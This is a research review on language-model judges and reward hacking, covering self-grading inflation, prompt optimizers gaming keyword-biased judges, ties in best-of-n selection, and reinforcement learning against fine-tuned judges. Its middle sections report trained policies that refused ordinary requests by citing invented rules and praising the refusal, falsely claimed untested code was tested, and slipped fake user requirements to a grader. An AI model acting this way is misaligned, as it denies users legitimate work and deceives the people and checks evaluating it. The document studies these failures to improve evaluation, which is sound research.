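As with the human grades in the essay experiment, most of the gain came early. The score from each run's own grader rose by 13 points at the first revision and 5 at the second. About half of the changes from round to round were within the grader's noise. On average, models also graded their own final work about 9 points higher than the other models did, although the strongest writers graded their own work more harshly.

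Alexander tested the graders by adding faults to a project that had scored 95% on average. Replacing its main finding with a wrong one lowered the average only to 92%. A careful human reader would presumably have taken off more points. The only human marks in the study are for 56 student projects, which the models graded 6 to 48 points lower, on average, than teaching assistants had.

Some researchers use a second AI reviewer to check whether revisions are real improvements. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a model guided by an AI reviewer revised 30 research papers over five rounds. That reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53, based on each paper's best revision. Scores from a separate AI reviewer also rose, which *AppliedScientist* takes as evidence of real gains.

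Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points with a single automated rewrite that changed a paper's style but not its science. They also found that AI reviewers' scores correlated much better with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15), so two AI reviewers could easily reward the same cosmetic changes.

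Pan and colleagues never paired an author with a judge from another model family. Such a pairing might have reduced the inflation. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared self-review with review by a model from another family, on tasks with known answers. A model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones and did not significantly improve its accuracy. Only a reviewer from another family produced a significant gain.

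GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are also far behind current models. *COBALT* (2026) still found considerable in-context reward hacking in newer models, but in coding tasks where the faulty feedback came from incorrect tests. Nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with a current model and people grading every draft.

### Prompts rewritten to please a judge

A bad edit to a shared prompt can do more damage than a bad revision to one essay because it can affect every later answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this problem in systems that review contracts and code, where one model rewrites a second model's instructions and keeps the edits that don't lower the second model's score.

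The clearest example is an agent that looks for clauses breaking company policy. Human contract reviewers had recorded whether each clause was a violation, which words were at fault, and why. A judge checked whether the agent's explanation meant the same as the reviewer's. This judge favored certain keywords, so the optimizer changed the agent's prompt to make every explanation open with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying violations did not change.

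The reference decisions and explanations came from people, but Wahi reports no human ratings of the agent's explanations before and after the edit. The judge had also been making mistakes in the other direction, in one case failing a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. Some of the explanations that passed after the edit may therefore have been correct all along. The unchanged precision shows that the agent got no better at finding violations, but not how many of its explanations deserved to pass.

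Both percentages probably come from small numbers of cases, since the policy suites had between 9 and 19 cases each. If each figure came from a single suite, 23.1% must be 3 of 13, and 80.0% must be either 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. The before and after figures therefore seem to cover different numbers of cases. Each figure also comes from a single run.

This is good evidence of exploitation but not of a rise and fall, since it has only two points and the measured precision stayed flat. Wahi's follow-up, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), draws the same distinction. It also explains that a limit on prompt edits can't substitute for a limit on KL distance, because one added line can change a model's behavior a great deal while a long addition may do almost nothing.

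One agent did get worse at its task, but because of a data-processing bug rather than the judge. The bug had reversed some of the human decisions, so the agent lost marks for correctly flagging missing tax clauses, and the optimizer therefore deleted the agent's tax rules.

Prompts tuned to one judge sometimes work with another. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used a Llama 3.3 judge to guide its search, and its prompts still scored higher than a rival method's when judges from other model families rescored the answers. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that, on legal questions, prompts tuned to lenient judges transferred well to strict ones, while prompts tuned to strict judges tended to overfit.

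#### The 54 code repositories

Wahi also tried to bring a different judge, not the one whose scores keywords had inflated, closer to expert opinion. This judge graded code quality from 1 to 5. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories in the benchmark, though he sometimes describes all 54 as expert-labeled. A model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores, on average, labeled the other 39.

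With its original prompt, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 25 of the 54 repositories. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric gave between 23 and 25 exact matches. Having the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, raised the number to 28. That was the best result of the six rounds, but only three more matches than with the original prompt.

The same prompt had matched human scores on 12 (80%) of a subset of 15 repositories used for tuning. If these are the 15 that the engineers scored, the judge matched only 16 (41%) of the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting on the small subset. Errors in the model-written labels could also explain it, because the other 39 repositories would all have labels written by a model.

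## Choosing the best of many answers with a judge

In best-of-n sampling, the policy's weights and prompt stay fixed, and the scorer only picks among the answers. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 very often gives two answers the same score, which the reward models in the experiments by Gao and colleagues almost never did. These ties change the effect of increasing n.

### What a larger n does when grades tie

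If several of the n answers to a prompt share the highest grade, the system picks one of them at random. The judge affects only which answers are in that top group, so best-of-n selects for whatever makes the judge give a 10 rather than a 9.

Suppose a judge gives a 10 to 10% of a policy's answers, a 9 to 30% and lower scores to the rest. It gives 10s only to answers with a long closing summary, which people find tedious. People's ratings average 6 for the answers the judge scored 10, 7 for those it scored 9 and 5 for the rest.

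| n | Chosen answer has a 10 | Chosen answer has a 9 | Chosen answer has less | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 5.70 |
| 4 | 34% | 53% | 13% | 6.40 |
| 6 | 47% | 48% | 5% | 6.44 |
| 16 | 81% | 19% | 0% | 6.18 |
| 64 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.00 |

At first, drawing more answers mostly replaces poor answers with 9s. Later it mostly replaces 9s with 10s, and the human rating falls. As with the pass/fail judge, the human rating levels off once nearly every batch contains a 10. But if people had rated the 10s at 4, it would have ended well below its starting point.

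Ties can reduce the benefit of choosing among answers even when the judge has no systematic biases. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same grade, the choice is random and its expected quality is 0.74, the average of the four. Drawing four answers then has no benefit over drawing one.

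### Good overall agreement, poor choices

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, to test how often this happens. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models: two from the same 70-billion-parameter model, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a much larger model. The judge graded each answer from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different grades. The gold standard was a stored reference score between 0 and 1.

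| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between grades and reference scores, all answers | 0.47 |
| The same correlation within a prompt | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal grades | 67% |
| Prompts with a tie for the highest grade | 99% |
| Prompts on which the judge's choice was the best answer | 31.6% |
| Share of the possible gain captured | 21.0% |

To get the correlation within a prompt, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its grades and reference scores. In the last row, 0% means the judge did no better than picking at random, and 100% means it always found the best answer.

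The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and the judge's grades reflect this. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Given those shares, differences between answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47, but best-of-n depends only on these differences.

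A judge can do much better on the overall measure and still be useless for choosing between answers. In this invented example, a judge grades two answers to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | True quality of the two answers | Judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 and 8 | 9 and 9 |
| Medium | 7 and 5 | 6 and 6 |
| Hard | 4 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

The overall correlation is 0.93, but best-of-2 picks at random within every pair. If the judge graded the worse answer in each pair 0.1 higher and the better one 0.1 lower, the correlation would still be 0.91, but best-of-2 would always pick the worse answer.

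The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at telling similar answers apart. Rescaling the grades to match the reference scores more closely also raised the overall correlation, but it barely changed the gain because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers.

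#### Breaking the ties

One way to break ties is to grade each answer several times and average the grades. On 500 of the prompts, averaging five grades cut the share with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points. Evidently, many of the ties held no clear preference for repeated grading to recover.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better than grading them separately in a test on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When separate grades had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which raised the overall figures somewhat.

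The advantage disappeared when the judge picked the best of four answers by comparing every pair. GPT-4.1-mini captured 26.2% of the gain with separate grades and 12.3% with comparisons, on 100 prompts. GPT-5 captured 79.8% and 68.6%, on 40 prompts. These samples are small, but they give no reason to assume that a gain in best-of-2 carries over to larger n.

#### Which model set the standard?

The reference scores probably didn't come from people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with reference labels from GPT-5. The later study names GPT-5 as the judge in its main test, which is hard to reconcile with the results: GPT-5 captured 21.0% of the gain in that test and 79.8% in the 40-prompt test. The earlier paper used a judge that cost a sixteenth as much as GPT-5, so the main test's grades may have come from that cheaper judge.

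If so, the 21.0% measures how well a weak judge imitates a strong one. The broader finding is more secure, because all five of the other judges Landesberg tried on 500 prompts had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. They captured from 18.6% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 69.4% (GPT-5.2) of the gain. If GPT-5 wrote the labels, GPT-5.2's lead may be partly due to similarity between the two models.

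#### Finding one sound answer among several flawed ones

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted the faults themselves, so they didn't need labels from a model. They copied records and reports from AI research agents, used a model to insert one specific error into each copy, and had two annotators check the results. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original strictly higher than the flawed copy.

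Because a tie counted as a failure, a judge could do worse than a coin toss. Qwen3-32B, for example, never scored the original higher when the error was in an agent's reasoning. The best judge for each type of error succeeded on 46% to 55% of pairs when it graded whole records or reports separately.

Accuracy fell further when judges had to find the original among four to seven flawed versions, especially in long records of an agent's work. Some of that drop is inevitable, since a random guess also succeeds less often with more candidates. The drop doesn't show that the chosen answers get worse as the number of candidates grows, and every flawed version contained a deliberate error.

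*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) points out that extra candidates give mediocre answers more chances to win through the judge's errors. A stronger judge with fewer candidates can therefore select better answers than a weaker judge with more. With only one or two candidates, however, even a strong judge has little to choose from.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

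*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that covers both best-of-n and training. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Programs checked every answer, so the gold standard was correctness. For each K from 1 to 32, the researchers calculated how often the answer a reward model scored highest among K answers was correct.

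On the coding benchmark MBPP Plus, many of the reward models overoptimized, choosing worse answers once K grew large enough. This happened even though K = 32 is a mild test, only about 2.5 nats by the usual formula. A reward model whose curve is still rising at K = 32 could easily peak later.

The benchmark has no such curves for judges, because comparing 32 answers at once is impractical for them. Frick and colleagues instead tested them on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer in 86% of mathematics pairs but only 54% of coding pairs, where the best reward model reached 74%. With a different grading prompt, Claude's accuracy in mathematics fell to 63%. These results suggest that a judge's best-of-n curve would vary a lot between subjects and prompts. But pairwise accuracy doesn't show where the curve would peak, because a judge may be right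 about most pairs and still overrate the rare answers that win when there are many to choose from.

#### Human votes on the trained models

Frick and colleagues also trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. DPO then trained its copy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to another from the same batch, which taught the copy to imitate best-of-16 choices. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models blind and cast 12,190 votes.

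The best of the nine models scored 1216 on Chatbot Arena's Elo-like scale, against 1178 for the model they all started from. That gap corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine scored below the starting model, but by less than the margin of error.

A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of answers that people had compared predicted these scores best. Its accuracy at ranking whole models predicted almost nothing, which fits Landesberg's finding that aggregate agreement can hide poor choices. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker subjects was especially informative, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one of them. The summary measures from the best-of-K curves predicted less than accuracy on individual pairs did, but Frick and colleagues suggest that they might matter more for training methods more prone to overoptimization than DPO.

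The reported correlation between the benchmark and the human scores is 0.77. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before singling out the best ones. Pairwise accuracy is worth checking, but this is weak evidence for preferring it to other measures.

All nine proxies were scalar reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how well a policy trained on a judge's choices would perform. On the human preference pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people 67.7% of the time, and the best reward model did so 66.6% of the time. If that measure also predicts training results for judges, GPT-4o should have made a competitive proxy, but the experiment didn't test this. Each policy received votes only after training had finished, so we can't tell from the votes whether performance peaked earlier.

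### When a best-of-n curve must peak

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out which errors in a proxy produce a rise and fall. As in the derivation of the KL formula, let u be an answer's position in the proxy's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that the best of n answers has density nuⁿ⁻¹. If q(u) is the average true quality at position u, the average true quality of the best of n answers is

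Q(n) = ∫ q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The shape of Q then depends on what happens to true quality at the two ends of the proxy's ranking.

| True quality near the bottom of the ranking | True quality near the top | Best-of-n curve |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Rises throughout |
| Rising | Falling | Rises, then falls |
| Falling | Rising | Falls, then rises |
| Falling | Falling | Falls throughout |

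Integrating by parts shows that the slope of Q at n is the average of q′(u), the slope of quality, with weights uⁿ(−log u). These weights are positive and shift towards the top of the ranking as n grows. So if quality is falling at the very top, Q must fall once n is large enough.

Khalaf and colleagues also conclude that the curve can change direction at most once. This holds if q changes direction at most once, but not in general. For example, a proxy might rank excellent answers in the middle and at the very top, with poor ones in between. As n grows, the chosen answer moves from the middle group through the poor group to the top group, so the curve can rise, fall and then rise again.

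The rise shown in the table can occur entirely between n = 0 and n = 1, where the formula works but nobody can draw a sample, so the observable curve only falls. Q(2) − Q(1) equals twice the covariance between q and u, so the best of 2 beats a random answer exactly when quality and the proxy's ranking are positively correlated. The curve therefore must peak if this correlation is positive and quality falls at the top of the ranking.

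A proxy doesn't have to be very bad to produce that combination. Suppose true quality equals u for the lowest-scoring 90% of answers, then falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.4 over the top tenth. A random answer has an average quality of 0.47. The best of 6 averages 0.70, but the best of 100 averages only 0.45. An accuracy test on random pairs could easily miss the drop in the top tenth.

The theory assumes that no two answers have the same proxy score, but a judge gives many answers the same grade, and the system chooses among tied answers at random. Once several answers have the top grade, adding more doesn't improve the choice, so the curve levels off at the average quality of top-grade answers. Whether it falls before that depends on how those answers compare with the ones a grade or two below. Human raters could check this by rating a sample from each grade.

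In their own experiments, Khalaf and colleagues used small reward models as proxies and AlpacaFarm's reward model as the gold scorer, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold score rose and then fell as selection increased, while with others any amount of selection lowered it. The experiments did not use a language-model judge to select answers or human raters to score them.

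### The missing curve

No study seems to have had a language-model judge choose the best of n answers, over a wide range of n, and then had people rate the chosen answers as the gold standard. In AlpacaFarm, ratings rose steadily up to the best of 1,024, but a reward model chose the answers and GPT-4 rated them.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to cover the widest range of answer counts tested with judges choosing directly. Two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each picked from 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers to medical and scientific questions. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40, with no sign of a fall. However, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the chosen answers, so any fault it shared with the judges would look like an improvement. The best of 40 is also at most 2.7 nats from the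 starting policy, far short of the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached.

Researchers could use the formula for Q(n) to run the missing experiment affordably. They could have a judge grade a thousand answers to each of many prompts, then ask people to rate a sample from across the judge's ranking, with extra ratings near the top. From those ratings they could estimate q(u), and then the whole human curve, without collecting new ratings for every n.

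## Fine-tuned judges scored by a stronger judge

In best-of-n, the policy never changes, so the judge only scores answers that the starting policy might plausibly have written. Reinforcement learning gives the policy hundreds of steps to adapt to its judge. Researchers tested this in a study published in March 2026, training policies directly on the scores of many language-model judges and tracking answer quality throughout training. Their gold score came from a stronger judge, not from people, and in some runs the stronger judge was badly wrong.

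### Small judges that imitate a large one

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It scored answers from Tulu 3, a public collection of preference data, in whole numbers from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Gao and colleagues used the same design with reward models instead of judges.

Some of the judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, printed a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and the researchers trained them in two stages. They first used distillation to teach the judge to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding agreement with gpt-oss-120b's verdicts. The largest reasoning judge had 8 billion parameters because reasoning judges take more compute to train and run.

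The researchers prompted the judges to prioritize following the user's instruction, then qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. They also told the judges to check whether an answer had been written to trick them into giving a high score, and to treat any such answer as very poor. They added this warning after seeing such tricks in preliminary runs.

The three policies trained against these judges with GRPO were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. A 1,200-step run with a reasoning judge took about five days and used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each for the policy, plus four more machines for the judge.

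### Judges that score without reasoning

The results with judges that did not reason looked much like the synthetic reward-model curves. Most policies eventually earned a 9, the highest possible score, from the judge they were training against. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell substantially. This happened with all three policies and all four sizes of judge, in runs of roughly 900 to 1,300 steps. With larger judges, the peak was generally higher and the decline came later, as Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models.

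The ceiling at 9 should limit the damage somewhat, since a group in which every answer scores 9 gives GRPO no training signal. So most of the decline probably happened before the ceiling could prevent it, while the policies' scores were still rising or while some prompts still had answers that scored below 9.

The researchers tried two remedies with the 14-billion-parameter judge, one of which was a KL penalty on the Llama policy at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. The gold score declined similarly at every strength, which fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that such a penalty doesn't improve it.

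The other remedy was a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b. The judge used the rubrics during its training and when scoring the policies. They made the judge agree more with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, but the judge still gave the policies high scores while their gold scores fell.

### Reasoning judges and a curve with no fall

Policies trained against reasoning judges again earned almost the highest possible scores from those judges, but this time their gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From these curves alone, a reader would probably conclude that reasoning judges resist exploitation and that the runs should have gone on longer.

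The researchers read the outputs and found that the policy had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b. Their main example is the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. It refused ordinary requests, citing a rule it had made up, then added what looked like an independent assessment praising the refusal.

In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused to write the essay, citing an invented rule. gpt-oss-120b accepted the rule as real, reasoned that refusing was correct, found no adversarial content in the answer, and gave it a 9 despite the warning in its prompt. The researchers then rewrote the prompt several times, including with rules aimed at this specific trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to catch it, even though OpenAI had trained the model with this kind of manipulation in mind.

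The sudden acceleration fits this account. Learning to write better essays would probably raise a policy's score gradually, but a policy that finds a trick worth several points on every prompt can improve very fast, because GRPO reinforces the trick wherever it appears. The researchers also think the policies found an effective strategy after enough exploration. A sharp late rise in a gold score is therefore a reason to read the outputs before treating it as real improvement.

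#### A second reference judge

A common safeguard is to check the result with a different judge and different prompts. The researchers did this with Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 250 creative writing prompts and those of o3-mini on 500 hard, mostly technical prompts. Almost everything differed from the training set-up, including the judge, the prompts and the use of comparisons instead of grades.

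They also trained a Llama policy against a pairwise judge, with each answer's reward equal to the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. A group of G answers has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair produces one win, so the average reward is always one half, provided the order of the answers doesn't affect the verdict. The average reward therefore doesn't indicate whether the policy is improving, so the researchers tracked progress with comparisons against GPT-4o instead. As before, the gold score collapsed when the judge gave its verdict immediately and rose when it reasoned first.

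| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, reasoning judge that grades single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5% | 47.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |

These win rates include the benchmark's statistical correction for style, so the correction did not remove the effect. Without the correction, the pairwise policy won 99.2% of the creative writing comparisons and 97.2% of the hard ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model is unlikely to have become as good as o3.

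In the published example, the pairwise policy did attempt the task, which makes its method harder to spot. The user had asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot of a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, said it had been tested, and then repeated the user's request with extra formatting requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 treated these requirements as the user's and marked the competing answer down for ignoring them. The policy's script would not run, because it calls a function that its video library doesn't have.

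Arena-Hard's prompt for technical questions instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. That answer is meant to serve as an independent standard, but GPT-4.1 had already seen both candidates, and its answer repeated the policy's script almost word for word. The instruction may help against cruder tricks. The creative writing prompt omits it, and the policy trained on single grades did far better there, though the opponents and types of question also differed.

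GPT-4.1 is not a fully independent check, since OpenAI developed both it and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers chose it over the benchmark's other standard judge, Google's Gemini 2.5, because GPT-4.1 gave more reproducible results. The policies that started from Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, so success against one reference judge doesn't always carry over to another. Both reference judges are much weaker than the best current models, which may recognize these tricks. It is not known whether a policy trained against copies of a current model would find new tricks.

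### Why agreement on ordinary answers was a poor guide

Before training any policies, the researchers measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a test set of ordinary answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random scores. For example, if disagreement is measured as the squared difference between two scores, and it averages 1 in practice but would average 8 by chance, alpha is 0.875, or 87.5 on the researchers' 100-point scale.

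Without fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 41.7 on this test when it graded immediately and 53.9 when it reasoned first. After fine-tuning, the judges without reasoning scored between 83.5 and 87.8, and reasoning no longer gave a consistent advantage. But judges with similar agreement could still produce very different policies.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Gold score during policy training |
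|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning, not fine-tuned | 53.1 | Improves only slightly |
| 8B, brief distilled reasoning | 79.9 | Severe exploitation |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Collapses |
| 4B, full distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, full distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
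| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapses |

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still failed. The two judges at about 86 differ by a tenth of a point, but only the policies trained against one of them fooled gpt-oss-120b. Agreement seems useful for ruling out very weak judges, such as the one without fine-tuning, but above about 85 it barely helped predict the shape of the curve.

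This matters because static tests are the main evidence that reasoning improves judges. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3 judges of up to 4 billion parameters with and without reasoning on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Such a test measures how often a judge is right about answers that nobody optimized against it, but the outcome of policy training depends on the worst mistake that the policy can find and repeat.

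#### Copying the reference judge's mistakes

Among the reasoning judges, the outcome depended on distillation from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers trained two judges with GRPO alone to agree with gpt-oss-120b's scores, without training on its reasoning. These judges still reasoned before scoring, but the policies trained against them behaved like those trained against judges that did not reason, earning top scores from their own judge and low ones from gpt-oss-120b.

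The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The researchers set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high effort and distilled each kind of reasoning into an 8-billion-parameter judge. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, respectively, before scoring. Policies reached high scores fastest against the low-effort judge and exploited it most severely. Policies trained against the medium-effort judge got higher gold scores, especially the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average scored lower than those trained against the high-effort judge. Some of the gap between low and high effort could come from training data, because the low-effort judge had about 125,000 examples and the other two had about 165,000.

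The researchers conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential for an effective judge. A less flattering interpretation is that a judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning step by step probably also learns its errors, so a policy that exploits those errors can get high scores from both judges. A judge trained only on scores makes more errors that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share, so gpt-oss-120b can still give low scores to a policy that exploits them.

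Distilled judges may also be harder to fool. They might reject all the simple tricks, leaving the policy with only those that also fool gpt-oss-120b. Both explanations could be partly true, and the published curves can't separate them. One test would be to take tricks that fool gpt-oss-120b but that no policy has trained on, and see whether distilled judges fall for them more often than judges trained without distillation. If they do, the distilled judges copied the weakness from gpt-oss-120b.

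A judge counts as "effective" here if the policy trained with it earned a high score from gpt-oss-120b. By that measure, one of the best judges in the experiment produced a policy that refused to do what users asked.

### When the answers come from newer models

Another limitation of the static tests is that fine-tuning a judge on one set of answers could bring back the problem of "stale" reward models, which a prompted judge avoids.

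Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with olympiad-level mathematics problems. They sampled answers from two groups of models, one older and weaker, the other newer and stronger. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so the gold standard was correctness. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both orders, which a random guesser would do 25% of the time.

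They fine-tuned three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using each of three training methods. On new questions, every judge trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. But the three models also did worse on the newer answers before any fine-tuning, by 2.7 to 4.7 points.

| Judges | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
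|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on older models' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

The drop is about 3.5 points with or without fine-tuning. Both test sets used the same questions, so the likely reason is that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. The drop alone therefore isn't evidence that fine-tuned judges become outdated.

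The last row is better evidence. Training on the newer models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 4.1 points but lowered it by 1.1 points on the older models' answers. If the newer answers were just better training data, accuracy should have risen on both. The judges evidently learned something specific to the models whose answers they trained on.

The effect also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many fields, the judges trained on older answers lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer ones. New questions could be a bigger problem than new answers. The largest judge, trained with DPO on the older models' mathematics answers, was right on 76.6% of pairs when the answers were new but it had seen the question in training, and on 68.6% when it had not seen the question.

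An obvious remedy is to keep training the judge on newer answers as the policy changes. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO and conclude that it adapts judges well, leaving two of the three with almost nothing to gain from a fresh start. Their table of results is less encouraging. Further training raised accuracy on the newer models' answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three judges, while training from scratch on newer answers raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points. (The text also gives a gain of 7.6 points for the largest judge trained from scratch with DPO, where the table implies 4.4.)

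A loss of a few points seems too small to explain why gold scores collapsed in the reinforcement learning runs. The newer models' answers in this test were attempts to solve the problems, and none of those models had been trained on the judge's rewards. Training a policy against a judge moves it towards whatever that judge overrates. This could do far more damage than an ordinary change of model, and a test on newer models' answers would not reveal it.

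### What a model-scored curve can hide

A reference judge's errors can delay a peak in the measured gold score or remove it. Let h(t) be people's average rating of the policy's answers after t hundred steps, and s(t) the amount by which the reference judge overrates them. The measured gold score is then g(t) = h(t) + s(t). It peaks where its slope is zero, so h′(t) = −s′(t) at the peak. If the judge overrates the answers more and more as training goes on, s′ is positive and h′ must be negative, so people's ratings are already falling when the measured score peaks.

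Suppose that people's ratings follow h(t) = 5 + 2t − t², which peaks after 100 steps.

| Reference judge's error | Measured gold score | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 2t − t² | 100 steps |
| t | 5 + 3t − t² | 150 steps |
| t² | 5 + 2t | None |

In the last row, the measured score rises linearly to 11 after 300 steps, while people's ratings drop from 5 to 2.

The collapses with non-reasoning judges are therefore fairly good evidence of exploitation, because gpt-oss-120b's scores fell despite any errors it shared with those judges. The steps at which its scores peaked are less reliable. People might well have preferred an earlier checkpoint, though their ratings could also peak later if gpt-oss-120b undervalued some real improvement. The rising curves with reasoning judges are evidence of improvement only if something else confirms it.

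AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 condition had an extreme form of this weakness. Improving a proxy by distillation makes the weakness worse, because the proxy becomes a closer copy of the reference judge, which is then less useful as a check.

#### The human check

The only human check in the March 2026 experiment was the researchers' own reading of about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. They found that the policy used the same strategy consistently. If all 100 outputs showed it and were a random sample, the true share is very probably above 97%. That is enough to establish what this policy was doing, and a panel of raters isn't needed to know that refusing to write a requested essay is a bad response.

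However, no independent human raters scored the policies at any checkpoint, so the experiment can't show whether answers really improved during the slow rise before step 700, or when people would first have noticed a decline. What the Qwen policies learned is also less clear, because the detailed examples come from Llama policies. Even votes on the finished policies, like those in LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, would have shown whether people preferred them to the starting models.

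A human curve would not have needed many ratings to reveal a failure this large. Suppose people prefer a policy's answers to a fixed opponent's 50% of the time before it learns to refuse, and 10% of the time afterwards. By the same statistical standard as before, the number of ratings needed at each checkpoint is

n = 2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9)/0.4² ≈ 17

At AlpacaFarm's price of about 30 cents a rating, that comes to roughly $5 per checkpoint. The training run used eight GPU machines for five days.

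## Rubric-graded training in medicine and science

The judges in that experiment gave each answer a single grade. When a judge marks written criteria one at a time, researchers can check whether a policy deserved each point it earned. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, made this check in two 2026 studies of policies trained on medical and science questions. In both, a general-purpose model prompted to grade answers supplied the reward, and stronger models supplied the gold score. People did not rate the trained policies' answers in either study.

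### Credit that stronger judges reject

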